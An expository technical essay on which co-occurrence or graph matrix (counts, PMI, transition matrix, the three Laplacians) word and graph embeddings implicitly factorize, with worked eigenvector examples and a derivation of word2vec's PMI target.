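# Which similarity matrix a neural network implicitly factorizes, and why spectral predictions depend on it

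## What it means for a network to factorize a similarity matrix

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. Training adjusts these numbers, along with the rest of the model, until the model predicts text well, and the resulting vectors often form recognisable shapes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the internal vectors for the months of the year lie in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do those for the days of the week. The circle describes little more than where the points sit. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, pushed a model's weekday vector along the arc from one day to the next, the model's behaviour changed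 in steps, more like seven separate states than continuous time.

One family of theories is meant to predict such shapes from the training data alone. The method is to fill a square table with numbers for how strongly each pair of words is associated, then compute the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns of values across the words. According to these theories, the months form a circle because using two of the eigenvectors as horizontal and vertical coordinates places them on one.

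Papers use different similarity matrices, which can all come from the same data but generally have different eigenvectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the months' circle from a matrix of how far each pair's co-occurrence exceeds chance. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) studies models that pick up a graph from their prompt, and uses edge weights divided by a measure of how well connected each node is. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) matches the vectors of graph-trained models to the top eigenvectors of a negative graph Laplacian in one passage and of the adjacency matrix in another.

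### From text to a weighted graph

Let a corpus be one long sequence of tokens. For a chosen context window T, the entry A_ij of the co-occurrence count matrix A is the number of times tokens i and j appear within T positions of each other in the corpus. Pairs are counted in both directions, so A is symmetric.

A symmetric table without negative entries is also a weighted graph, in which each word is a node and A_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j. A graph can also generate a corpus, which is the list of nodes a random walker visits as it steps between neighbours. This is why work on word embeddings and work on small graph-trained models can share one theory. The correspondence gets looser once a theorist transforms the counts. A logarithm, for instance, can make entries negative, and a negative edge weight can't represent a number of steps. The transformed table still has eigenvectors,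 though, and people still refer to it as "the graph".

### Eigenvectors in a two-word table

Suppose the table M for two words has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying M by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), the same vector three times as long, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying M by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Most other vectors change direction when multiplied by M.

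An eigenvector assigns one number to every word. Here (1, 1) gives both words the same value and (1, −1) gives them opposite values. An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is a mode, and the modes add up to the original table. The mode with eigenvalue 3 contributes 1.5 to all four entries. The mode with eigenvalue 1 contributes 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, so the two sum to the original 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Any symmetric table of n words breaks up into n modes with eigenvectors at right angles.

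### Factorizing the table

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* analyzed the word-embedding program word2vec as a matrix factorization. The program learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is context. If the focus vectors are the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors are the rows of a matrix C, then the entries of W Cᵀ are the inner products between focus and context vectors. Training depends on the vectors only through these inner products, so it in effect fits W Cᵀ to some matrix M. The factorization is implicit because the program never builds M. Levy and Goldberg asked which matrix M is, and later work took up the question in that form.

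The factorization W Cᵀ ≈ M is untied. A tied model uses one set of vectors for both W and C, so W Wᵀ ≈ M. In a language model, weight tying means using the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens.

If each vector had as many dimensions as there are words, an untied model could reproduce any M exactly. Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions. For example, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) used 200 dimensions for 10,000 words in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. A product of matrices with d columns can hold at most d modes, so the model has to leave out any further modes of M. Which modes it leaves out depends on how error is measured.

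Plain squared error is the sum over all pairs of (w_i·w_j − M_ij)², and the two-word table shows which modes minimize it. If the embeddings have one dimension and we keep the mode with eigenvalue 3, both words get the number √1.5, about 1.22, and every inner product is 1.5. Each of the four entries is then wrong by 0.5, for a total squared error of 1. If we keep the mode with eigenvalue 1 instead, each entry is wrong by 1.5, for a total of 9. In both cases the error is the square of the eigenvalue left out. In general, the best approximation with d modes keeps the d eigenvalues with the largest absolute values (the Eckart–Young theorem). Karkada and colleagues proved in 2025 that a simplified word2vec with tied vectors minimizes exactly this kind of error. Its best embeddings are the top d eigenvectors of a known M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, provided those eigenvalues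 are not negative.

The proof assumes that every pair's error counts equally. Word2vec gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs, as Levy and Goldberg pointed out, and with arbitrary weights the problem is computationally hard and has no known solution formula. But the problem can be solved if the weight on each pair is a product g_i g_j of one number per word. The relevant eigenvectors are then those of the rescaled table with entries √g_i M_ij √g_j. Changing the weights can therefore change the matrix whose eigenvectors matter, even though the target M stays the same.

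Tying also limits the model because W Wᵀ can never have a negative eigenvalue. For any x, xᵀ W Wᵀ x is the squared length of Wᵀx. For example, if two words always appear beside each other and never beside themselves, their table has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1 for (1, 1) and −1 for (1, −1). A tied model's best approximation has 0.5 in all four entries, however many dimensions it uses. An untied model can reproduce the table exactly in two dimensions, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the words' focus vectors and the same two vectors swapped as their context vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues make the same point about networks that memorize a graph, where the negative modes are the ones that give neighbouring nodes opposite signs.

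### What the factorization leaves free

Rotating all the vectors of a tied model together leaves their inner products unchanged, because (WU)(WU)ᵀ = WWᵀ for any rotation or reflection U. The loss is therefore the same for every orientation, and a single coordinate of an embedding has no meaning by itself. A theory of this kind predicts the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, and hence the shapes they form.

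Untied models constrain W less. Multiplying W by any invertible matrix B and C by the transposed inverse of B leaves the product W Cᵀ unchanged. B can stretch as well as rotate, so a circle in W can become an ellipse while C changes to compensate. Because of this freedom, Levy and Goldberg had to decide how much of each mode's strength to give to the word vectors when they factorized tables directly. For two modes of strength 9 and 1, the word vectors could spread along them in the ratio 9:1 (all the strength goes to W), 3:1 (an even split) or 1:1 (none of it does). All three choices reproduce M equally well.

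The target alone doesn't determine how W and C share each mode's strength, but the starting point of training can. Karkada and colleagues (2026) assume that C begins as a rotated copy of W. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference WᵀW − CᵀC never changes. It starts at zero, so W and C stay balanced, and each takes the square root of a mode's strength, which is the absolute value of its eigenvalue. Modes with eigenvalues −4 and 4 therefore spread the word vectors equally far, and the two can't be told apart from the word vectors alone.

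### Reading the modes with principal component analysis

The standard way to avoid the rotation problem is to use the Gram matrix G = W Wᵀ, which contains the inner products of the word vectors with one another and doesn't change when the vectors are rotated. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same information. It subtracts the average from the vectors of interest, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to that, and so on. The resulting coordinates come from the eigenvectors of the mean-centred Gram matrix HGH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts an average over n words. If the embeddings reproduce M, we can predict these coordinates from the centred M. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) gives the i-th PCA coordinate of a word x as √λ_i v_i(x), where λ_i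 is the i-th largest positive eigenvalue of the centred matrix and v_i is its eigenvector.

Centring the word vectors can remove the mode with the largest eigenvalue. In two dimensions, the words with table rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) get the vectors (1.22, 0.71) and (1.22, −0.71). Their average is (1.22, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.71) and (0, −0.71). The pattern that separates the two words is now the first principal component.

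When co-occurrence between months depends only on the interval between them, one mode gives all twelve the same value, and centring removes only that mode, as the theory requires. The remaining modes include a cosine and a sine that go through one cycle per year and have equal eigenvalues. If these are the strongest, plotting one against the other puts the months 30 degrees apart on a circle. Historical years don't form a cycle, since 1700 is not next to 2020. The constant vector is therefore not an eigenvector, and centring changes the other modes too, as Karkada and colleagues note in the 2026 paper. Anyone making a prediction for years has to state whether it refers to the matrix before or after centring.

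Spectral predictions can also depend on whether one diagonalizes all of M or only a block of it. The months, for example, are twelve words in a vocabulary of perhaps 25,000. One can find the eigenvectors of the 12×12 block of M for the months, or factorize all of M and then look at the twelve corresponding rows of W. The two methods agree when M has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce M in full. With a few hundred dimensions, they may disagree.

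### The choices inside a spectral prediction

A spectral prediction is a claim that the main directions of a representation match certain eigenvectors of a specified matrix. Specifying the matrix involves several decisions that are easy to miss.

Researchers must choose which word pairs to count. Levy and Goldberg dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times in their Wikipedia corpus, which left 189,533 words. In 2026 Karkada and colleagues kept the 25,000 most frequent words and deleted the others from the text, which moved the words on either side of a deletion closer together. Levy and Goldberg counted two words to each side of a given word, while Karkada and colleagues counted sixteen, with weights that decrease with distance, so that an adjacent pair adds sixteen times as much as a pair sixteen words apart.

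A theorist must also choose how to handle word frequency. Common words co-occur with everything, and the theorist can keep this effect, divide each row by its total, or divide each entry by the value expected by chance. This choice matters a lot even with only two words. Suppose a common word occurs near itself 8 times and near a rare word 2 times, and the rare word occurs near itself 2 times. The table below gives the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue for three matrices built from those counts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words co-occur to how often they would if they were independent.

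| Matrix | Rows | Leading eigenvector (common word, rare word) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw counts | (8, 2), (2, 2) | (0.96, 0.29) |
| Each row divided by its total | (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| PMI, natural logarithm | (0.11, −0.36), (−0.36, 0.56) | (0.48, −0.87) |

With raw counts, the leading pattern mostly reflects which word is more common. Dividing by row totals makes that pattern flat, so it carries no information about either word. PMI gives a pattern that separates the two words.

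Whether to take the logarithm is another choice. PMI is log r, where r is the ratio of actual co-occurrence to the chance level, so it drops to minus infinity for a pair that never co-occurs. The normalized excess co-occurrence matrix M*, which both papers by Karkada and colleagues use, has entries 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). The two measures nearly agree at r = 1.75, where PMI is 0.56 and M* is 0.55, but at r = 0, M* is only −2. Without this lower bound, a few very large negative entries would dominate a squared-error fit.

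The last thing to specify is which end of the spectrum the factorization keeps. Under squared error, tied vectors keep the largest positive eigenvalues, and untied vectors keep the eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value. Changing the sign of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors but reverses their order. Graph theorists usually write the Laplacian with the opposite sign from the one Noroozizadeh and colleagues use, so the same smooth patterns are at the top of the spectrum in one convention and at the bottom in the other.

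## Counts, transition matrices and the three graph Laplacians

The name "graph Laplacian" covers several different matrices. Von Luxburg noted in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) that there is no agreed convention and that each author tends to give the name to the matrix they use. The choice between Laplacians and plain counts dates back to at least 1973, when Donath and Hoffman proposed splitting graphs with the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix and Fiedler linked two-way splits to the second eigenvector of a Laplacian.

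All the candidates start from the co-occurrence count matrix A. The degree d_i of node i is the sum of row i of A, so a word's degree is its total co-occurrence count, and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Dividing each row of A by its degree gives the transition matrix P = D⁻¹A, whose entry A_ij/d_i is the probability that a random walker at node i steps to node j. The three graph Laplacians are the combinatorial Laplacian L = D − A, the random-walk Laplacian L_rw = I − P, and the symmetric normalized Laplacian L_sym = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which divides each count A_ij by √(d_i d_j).

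In the earlier example, the common word has counts (8, 2) and degree 10, and the rare word has counts (2, 2) and degree 4. The table lists the unit-length eigenvectors of each matrix, each followed by its eigenvalue.

| Matrix | Rows | Eigenvectors (common word, rare word) and eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (8, 2), (2, 2) | (0.96, 0.29): 8.61; (0.29, −0.96): 1.39 |
| P | (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71): 1; (0.37, −0.93): 0.3 |
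| L_rw | (0.2, −0.2), (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71): 0; (0.37, −0.93): 0.7 |
| L_sym | (0.2, −0.32), (−0.32, 0.5) | (0.85, 0.53): 0; (0.53, −0.85): 0.7 |
| L | (2, −2), (−2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71): 0; (0.71, −0.71): 4 |

The common word's count of 8 with itself has no effect on L, because a self-count adds equally to D and A and cancels when A is subtracted from D. It does affect P and the normalized Laplacians, because they divide by the degree, which includes the self-count.

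### How the eigenvectors are related

P and L_rw have the same eigenvectors. If Pu = μu, then L_rw u = u − Pu = (1 − μ)u, so an eigenvalue of 1 for P becomes 0 for L_rw, and the order of the eigenvalues reverses. The eigenvectors of L_sym are those of L_rw with the ith entry multiplied by √d_i. Because L_sym = D^(1/2) L_rw D^(−1/2), if L_rw u = λu, then w = D^(1/2)u satisfies L_sym w = λw. In the table, multiplying (0.37, −0.93) by (√10, √4) entry by entry and rescaling gives (0.53, −0.85).

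P isn't symmetric, because the walker steps from the common word to the rare one with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.5. No tied model can reproduce P, since W Wᵀ is always symmetric. An untied model can, but the best squared-error fit to an asymmetric matrix comes from its singular vectors, which generally differ from its eigenvectors. Here the leading singular vector on the word side is (0.77, 0.64), while the leading eigenvector is the flat (0.71, 0.71). So a theory that predicts the eigenvectors of P has to explain why training would produce them instead of singular vectors.

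When every node has the same degree d, L = dI − A, so an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ is also an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue d − μ and of L_rw with eigenvalue 1 − μ/d. The largest eigenvalues of A therefore correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of each Laplacian. For such regular graphs, the choice of matrix is mostly a matter of convenience, as *A brief introduction to Spectral Graph Theory* (2016) puts it.

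The relation generally fails when degrees are unequal. Two symmetric matrices share a full set of eigenvectors exactly when they commute. For A and L = D − A, this requires AD = DA, or A_ij d_j = d_i A_ij for every pair of nodes i and j. Every edge must then connect two nodes of equal degree, so in a connected graph all nodes must have the same degree.

Even matrices with the same eigenvectors can order them differently. Lutzeyer and Walden (2017), in *Comparing Graph Spectra of Adjacency and Laplacian Matrices*, built a graph from nine separate pairs of nodes and one group of 18 nodes that all connect to each other. Degrees are equal within each piece, so all the matrices share a set of eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of A are 17 once, 1 nine times and −1 for the rest, so a one-dimensional factorization of A represents only the large group. L has ten zeros, one for each piece, followed by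 nine eigenvalues of 2 from the pairs and seventeen of 18 from the large group. L_rw also has ten zeros, but the large group's seventeen eigenvalues of about 1.06 come before the pairs' nine eigenvalues of 2.

The first ten eigenvectors of either L or L_rw separate the ten pieces, but additional eigenvectors split different pieces. When Lutzeyer and Walden clustered the nodes with the first 19 eigenvectors of L, every pair broke into single nodes and the large group stayed whole. With the first 27 eigenvectors of L_rw, the large group broke into 18 single nodes and the pairs stayed whole.

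### What mean-centring removes

Each of these matrices has one eigenvector that mostly describes overall level or frequency. This eigenvector is constant for L, whose rows sum to zero, and for P, whose rows sum to one, and therefore also for L_rw. For L_sym, its entries are √d_i. For A, it is constant only if all degrees are equal, because multiplying A by the all-ones vector gives the degrees. On any other connected graph, A's leading eigenvector has positive entries of varying size.

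If the constant vector is an eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, centring removes that mode and leaves the others unchanged, as with the twelve months. The constant vector is an eigenvector of L, and of A when the graph is regular. The first pattern to look for after centring is the Fiedler vector, the Laplacian eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue.

The non-constant eigenvectors of L_rw average to zero only when each node is weighted by its degree. In the two-word example, the degree-weighted sum 10 × 0.37 − 4 × 0.93 is zero up to rounding, while the unweighted average of 0.37 and −0.93 is −0.28. If these eigenvectors are used as coordinates, centring shifts all the points equally and preserves their shape. The principal components still may not align with the coordinate axes, because the centred eigenvectors are not generally orthogonal.

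Centring does not fully remove the leading mode of A or L_sym on an irregular graph. In a star graph with one hub connected to 17 outer nodes, the leading eigenvector of A gives the hub √17, about 4.12, for every 1 it gives an outer node. Subtracting the average leaves 27% of the vector's squared length, with the hub's entry positive and the outer nodes' entries negative. This eigenvector is the only one of A's with a positive eigenvalue, so the first principal component of a tied model's vectors separates the hub from the outer nodes. In a language model, a leading component that tracks word frequency could have the same origin. It would be a mistake to match that component to A's second eigenvector on the assumption that centring had removed the first.

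### Smoothness, with and without degrees

Suppose a vector f gives node i the number f_i. Its Dirichlet energy measures how much these numbers differ across edges:

E(f) = fᵀLf = ½ Σ_ij A_ij (f_i − f_j)²

Expanding the square shows that this equals fᵀLf, since the squared terms add up to Σ d_i f_i² = fᵀDf and the cross terms to −fᵀAf. A difference between the two ends of an edge adds more energy when the edge is heavier, so low-energy patterns change slowly across the graph. The constant pattern has zero energy. If the graph has several separate pieces, any pattern constant on each piece also has zero energy, so L has as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has pieces.

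The Fiedler vector of L has the least energy among vectors with Σ f_i = 0 and Σ f_i² = 1. The Fiedler vector of L_rw minimizes the same energy under the degree-weighted constraints Σ d_i f_i = 0 and Σ d_i f_i² = 1. L_sym gives the same solution as L_rw in the rescaled variable g_i = √d_i f_i. The size constraint keeps the vector from shrinking to zero, and it determines whether a large value on a well-connected node counts for more than one on a poorly connected node.

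A fits into the same scheme. Rearranging the energy formula gives

fᵀAf = Σ d_i f_i² − E(f)

The leading eigenvector of A maximizes this expression with Σ f_i² fixed. A pattern can therefore give a large value by being smooth or by having its largest values on high-degree nodes. If Σ d_i f_i² is fixed instead, the degree term is constant, and maximizing fᵀAf is the same as minimizing the energy. The solutions are then the eigenvectors of P.

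*Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) describes in one framework the two kinds of embedding algorithm that correspond to these two problems. Belkin and Niyogi's Laplacian eigenmaps method finds node vectors z_i that minimize Σ A_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖², the total weighted squared distance between neighbours. A further constraint is needed to rule out placing all nodes at the same point, which would give a loss of zero. The constrained coordinates solve Lf = λDf, which is the eigenvector equation of L_rw multiplied through by D. Matrix factorization instead fits the inner products z_i·z_j to the entries of A, so its solution comes from the eigenvectors of A.

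A squared-error factorization of L keeps its roughest patterns rather than its smooth ones, because the roughest have the largest eigenvalues. An untied fit to −L keeps the same rough patterns, and the best tied fit to −L sets every vector to zero. A fit to cI − L keeps the smooth patterns first if c is large enough, because this matrix has the eigenvectors of L with eigenvalues c − λ. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute smooth embeddings to a "negative Laplacian", but a plain squared-error fit to −L would not produce them, so something else must account for them.

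### Ratio cut and normalized cut

Laplacian eigenvectors also approximate the best way to divide a graph in two. Call the groups S and T, and let cut(S, T) be the total weight of the edges between them. Minimizing the cut alone often splits off a single node, which is a poor clustering. Two common objectives avoid this by dividing by the size of the groups:

RatioCut = cut(S, T)/|S| + cut(S, T)/|T|

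Ncut = cut(S, T)/vol(S) + cut(S, T)/vol(T)

Here |S| is the number of nodes in S and vol(S) is the sum of their degrees.

The link to L comes from a vector f with only two values, √(|T|/|S|) on S and −√(|S|/|T|) on T. Its entries sum to zero, its squared length is the number of nodes n, and its energy is n times the ratio cut. Finding the vector of this form with the lowest energy is NP-hard. If the entries of f may take any real values with the same sum and squared length, the solution is the Fiedler vector of L, and the signs of its entries give an approximate division. The same steps with vol in place of the number of nodes lead from the normalized cut to the Fiedler vector of L_rw.

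The normalized cut also has a random-walk interpretation, which von Luxburg credits to Meila and Shi. It equals the probability that a walker in S steps to T plus the probability that a walker in T steps to S, when the walk starts from its long-run distribution. It is therefore low only when a walker in either group usually stays there. The ratio cut can be low even for a group of many nodes with hardly any edges among them, because it measures a group's size by its nodes rather than its edges.

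Replacing a two-valued vector with a real-valued one can lead to a much worse cut. Guattery and Miller constructed ladder-shaped graphs of 4k nodes, with some rungs missing, in which the best balanced cut crosses two edges. The Fiedler vector of L instead divides these graphs lengthwise and cuts k edges, so its ratio cut is k/2 times the best one. A representation can therefore match the Fiedler vector without capturing the graph's best division.

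### Hubs and poorly connected nodes

The degree term in fᵀAf explains why A's leading eigenvectors can concentrate on hubs. Suppose a hub in an unweighted graph has k neighbours, and f is 1/√2 on the hub, 1/√(2k) on each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. This unit vector has half its squared length on the hub, and fᵀAf is at least √k, so A's largest eigenvalue is also at least √k. If the rest of the graph has no comparably large eigenvalue, the leading eigenvector concentrates on the hub and its neighbours.

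Several hubs can push other structure out of a small embedding. Consider a graph with three separate pieces: a star with 100 outer nodes, a star with 81, and a connected group in which every node has eight neighbours. The largest eigenvalues of A for these pieces are 10, 9 and 8, respectively. A tied two-dimensional factorization represents the two stars and puts the whole group at the origin. An untied one needs five dimensions to represent the group, because the stars also have eigenvalues of −10 and −9. In P, each piece has an eigenvalue of 1, so hubs have no such advantage. Von Luxburg discourages using A's eigenvectors for clustering for a similar reason. The two largest eigenvalues may come from the same cluster, leaving another cluster unrepresented.

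L has the opposite weakness. A pattern that is 1 on node i and 0 elsewhere has energy d_i, which is low when the node has few or light edges. According to von Luxburg, eigenvectors of L are informative only if their eigenvalues are well below the smallest degree in the graph, and otherwise they concentrate on single nodes. In her example of 200 points in four clusters, the second, third and fourth eigenvectors show the clusters when similarity falls off quickly with distance. When it falls off five times more slowly, only the constant eigenvector and one other have eigenvalues below the smallest degree. The normalized Laplacians do not have this problem. In a table of word counts, the poorly connected nodes are the rare words, so many of L's smoothest non-constant patterns would probably single out one rare word each, while A's leading patterns would centre on the most common words.

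The tutorial also recommends L_rw over L_sym. If a graph consists of disconnected clusters, the eigenvectors of L_rw with eigenvalue 0 can be constant on each cluster, while those of L_sym also vary with √d_i, where d_i is the degree of node i. With L_sym, a node of very low degree therefore has an entry near zero and is hard to distinguish from nodes outside its cluster.

How much the choice of matrix matters depends on the spread of degrees. Lutzeyer and Walden proved that, once the spectra are shifted and rescaled to be comparable, corresponding eigenvalues of L and L_rw differ by at most 2(d_max − d_min)/(d_max + d_min). For A and L_rw the factor of 2 becomes 3, and for A and L the bound is (d_max − d_min)/2. All three bounds are zero on a regular graph. In a well-known friendship network of 34 karate club members, degrees run from 1 to 17, and the bound for L and L_rw is 1.78. The eigenvalues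 of L_rw all lie between 0 and 2, so this bound guarantees almost nothing, and word frequencies vary far more than the degrees in this network.

The karate club later split in two, so clusterings of its members can be checked against the actual split. Lutzeyer and Walden clustered the 34 members using the first two eigenvectors of each matrix. Clustering with A placed everyone on the correct side, while L_rw led to one error and L to six. A did best here even though von Luxburg advises against it, but the network is small and A beat L_rw by only one member.

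### Two groupings of the same brains

Priebe, Park and colleagues (2019) made a much larger comparison in *On a two-truths phenomenon in spectral graph clustering*. They used 114 brain-connection graphs, or connectomes, from 57 people with two diffusion MRI scans each. Each node was a small region of the brain, and an edge joined two regions if estimated nerve fibres connected them. After they dropped nodes without suitable labels and kept the largest connected piece, each graph had about 40,000 nodes and two million edges. Every node was labelled by hemisphere (left or right) and by tissue (grey or white matter).

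The team embedded each graph once with A and once with D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). They call the second method Laplacian embedding. Its matrix equals I − L_sym, so it has the eigenvectors of L_sym, not those of L. For both matrices, they kept the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues were largest in absolute value and multiplied each by the square root of that absolute value. An untied factorization with balanced factors does the same. They then clustered the points with a Gaussian mixture model.

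The hemisphere labels split the graph into two groups with many connections within each and few between them, a pattern called affinity structure. The tissue labels give a core–periphery structure, in which white matter is densely connected within itself, while connections within grey matter and between the two tissues are sparse. The two tissues therefore differ in degree as well as in which nodes they connect to. Earlier theory for random graphs with two groups had generally favoured the normalized matrix for affinity structure and A for core–periphery structure.

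To test this, Priebe and colleagues averaged the connectomes into a model with four groups, one for each combination of hemisphere and tissue, and generated random graphs from it. Using two dimensions and two clusters, they recovered the left and right hemispheres from the normalized matrix and grey and white matter from A, each in more than 95% of simulations. Recovery meant an adjusted Rand index above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

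Priebe and colleagues found the same pattern in almost all of the 114 real brain graphs. Clusters from the normalized matrix matched the hemispheres better than the tissues, and the reverse was true for A. This comparison is less controlled than the simulations, because the numbers of dimensions and clusters also differed between the matrices. An automatic procedure chose 30 to 60 dimensions and 2 to 20 clusters for the normalized matrix, and 2 to 20 dimensions and 10 to 50 clusters for A. The simulations held both numbers fixed and changed only the matrix.

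Neither grouping is an error. If a network's representation of such a graph separated the hemispheres, the result would be some evidence for a normalized matrix over A, but only because the graph has a second, degree-related division that A would predict instead. On a graph with no such division, both matrices might predict the same split. *Beyond the Laplacian* (2025) cites the connectome result as a reason to test other matrices in graph neural networks, where most work uses the Laplacian by default.

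### Dividing out density

Degree correction can also go further than it does in P. In *Diffusion maps*, Coifman and Lafon (2006) studied points sampled from a smooth curve or surface, with edge weights that decrease with distance. A point in a crowded region has many close neighbours, so its degree estimates the local sampling density. Their method first divides each weight A_ij by (d_i d_j)^α, where the user chooses α. It then computes new degrees from the new weights, divides each row by its new degree, and uses the eigenvectors of the resulting transition matrix as coordinates.

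With α = 0, the initial division changes nothing, so the result is the ordinary P. Coifman and Lafon showed that sampling density still affects its eigenvectors, even though each row sums to one. With α = 1, the eigenvectors depend only on the shape of the curve or surface in the limit of many points and very short-range weights. Setting α = ½ suits data from certain physical systems, where density carries information about the system's energy. The initial division then produces D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), the matrix inside L_sym, but the row division that follows changes the eigenvectors.

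They demonstrated the difference on three closed curves with unevenly spaced points, using the first two non-constant eigenvectors as coordinates. With α = 1, each curve became a perfect circle, and the points kept their original spacing along it. With α = 0, the embedding tended to form corners where the points were dense. A distorted ring can therefore come from uneven sampling as well as from the relations between the items.

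For words, the closest counterpart to density is frequency. At α = 1, the initial division gives A_ij/(d_i d_j), which is, up to a constant, the ratio whose logarithm is PMI. The analogy is loose because a point in a diffusion map has a high degree when many other points lie near it, while a word can have a high degree just because it occurs often. The guarantee for α = 1 also assumes that the points lie close to a smooth surface and that their number grows quickly enough as the range of the weights shrinks. A vocabulary has a fixed number of words, and they need not lie near any smooth surface.

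## Which matrix each training loss selects

Word2vec trains on word pairs, adjusting its word vectors to lower a loss that measures how badly the model predicts those pairs. The loss determines which matrix the vectors' inner products approach, and a small change to the loss can lead to a different matrix.

Levy and Goldberg analysed the skip-gram version of word2vec with negative sampling. For every pair of words within the context window, the program draws k random noise words and pairs each with the same focus word. The model is trained to distinguish the real pair from the noise pairs. It computes the probability that a pair is real as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the inner product of the focus vector and the context vector.

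### Deriving the PMI matrix

Let N be the sum of all entries of A. Word i is the focus word d_i times, and each time the program draws k noise words. If it draws them in proportion to frequency, each draw is word j with probability d_j/N, so i and j meet as a noise pair about k d_i d_j/N times. The part of the loss that involves this pair is

ℓ(x) = −A_ij log σ(x) − k (d_i d_j/N) log σ(−x)

Real occurrences push x up and noise occurrences push it down. The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), so

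ℓ′(x) = −A_ij σ(−x) + k (d_i d_j/N) σ(x)

Setting this to zero and using σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x gives

e^x = A_ij N/(k d_i d_j)

The ratio of actual co-occurrence to the chance level is r = A_ij N/(d_i d_j). The best inner product is therefore log r − log k, or PMI − log k.

In the earlier two-word example, N is 14. The common word and the rare word co-occur twice, and the chance level is 10 × 4/14, or about 2.86, so r is 0.7. The loss is lowest when the inner product of their vectors is −0.36 for k = 1 and −1.97 for k = 5.

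The log k term lowers every entry by the same amount, but it still changes the eigenvectors. In the two-word PMI table with k = 1, the eigenvalues are 0.76 and −0.08, and a one-dimensional squared-error fit keeps the pattern that separates the words. With k = 5, the eigenvalues are 0.71 and −3.25, and an untied fit keeps the nearly flat pattern (0.75, 0.67). Subtracting each row's mean and then each column's mean removes log k, so predictions depend on k only if they use the uncentred table.

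The same steps work for many other losses. According to *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019), any loss that is a sum of terms, each involving a single inner product, amounts to a matrix factorization. Word2vec's other algorithm, which predicts a word from several context words at once, doesn't have such a loss. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) points out that the algorithm learns probabilities over more than two words, which a matrix can't represent.

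### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that every inner product can vary independently, but Levy and Goldberg used at most 1,000 dimensions for their 189,533 words, which is too few for that. The loss then determines which inner products miss their targets. Near its minimum, the loss for a pair is roughly a squared error with weight ab/(a + b), where a is the pair's count and b is k times the count expected by chance. With k = 1, for pairs that occur as often as chance predicts, a pair that occurs 10,000 times has weight 5,000 and a pair that occurs once has weight 0.5.

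This matters for rare words because PMI tends to inflate the association of low-frequency pairs, as *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) notes. Suppose N is one billion and two words of degree 10 occur together once. Then r is 10 million and PMI is 16.1. If word2vec leaves their inner product at 5, its loss is less than 0.01 above the minimum. In a plain squared-error fit to the PMI table, the same miss would add more than 120 to the loss.

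For a pair that never occurs, A_ij is zero and only the noise term remains. The loss keeps falling as x becomes more negative, so the target is −∞. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (Dey, Singer and colleagues, 2023) points out that most word pairs in a finite corpus never occur. Training is still possible because the gradient shrinks as x falls, and at x = −5 it is less than 1% of its maximum. A direct decomposition requires replacing the infinite entries first.

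Levy and Goldberg object to setting the entries for unseen pairs to zero because this ranks them above observed pairs that occur less often than chance predicts. A pair that occurs once where chance predicts 100 occurrences would have an entry of −4.6, while a pair that never occurs would have an entry of 0. They used positive PMI, which replaces all negative entries with zero, and a shifted version, max(PMI − log k, 0). Both discard information about which words co-occur less often than chance predicts. Dey and colleagues prefer to treat unseen pairs as missing data. If any two words could co-occur in a large enough corpus, the true PMI is finite and the −∞ comes only from the limited sample size.

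Word2vec's usual settings also break the assumption about noise words. The program draws them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words more likely to appear as noise. According to *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), this adds ¼ log p_j and a constant to each entry of the target, where p_j is the frequency of the context word. If one context word is 10,000 times as frequent as another, its whole column rises by 2.3 relative to the other's. The target is no longer symmetric, so tied vectors can't reproduce it in any number of dimensions. Williams and Heidenreich (2022), in *To Know by the Company Words Keep*, consider text in which words co-occur only by chance. PMI is zero everywhere in such text, but with these settings the inner products still depend on word frequency.

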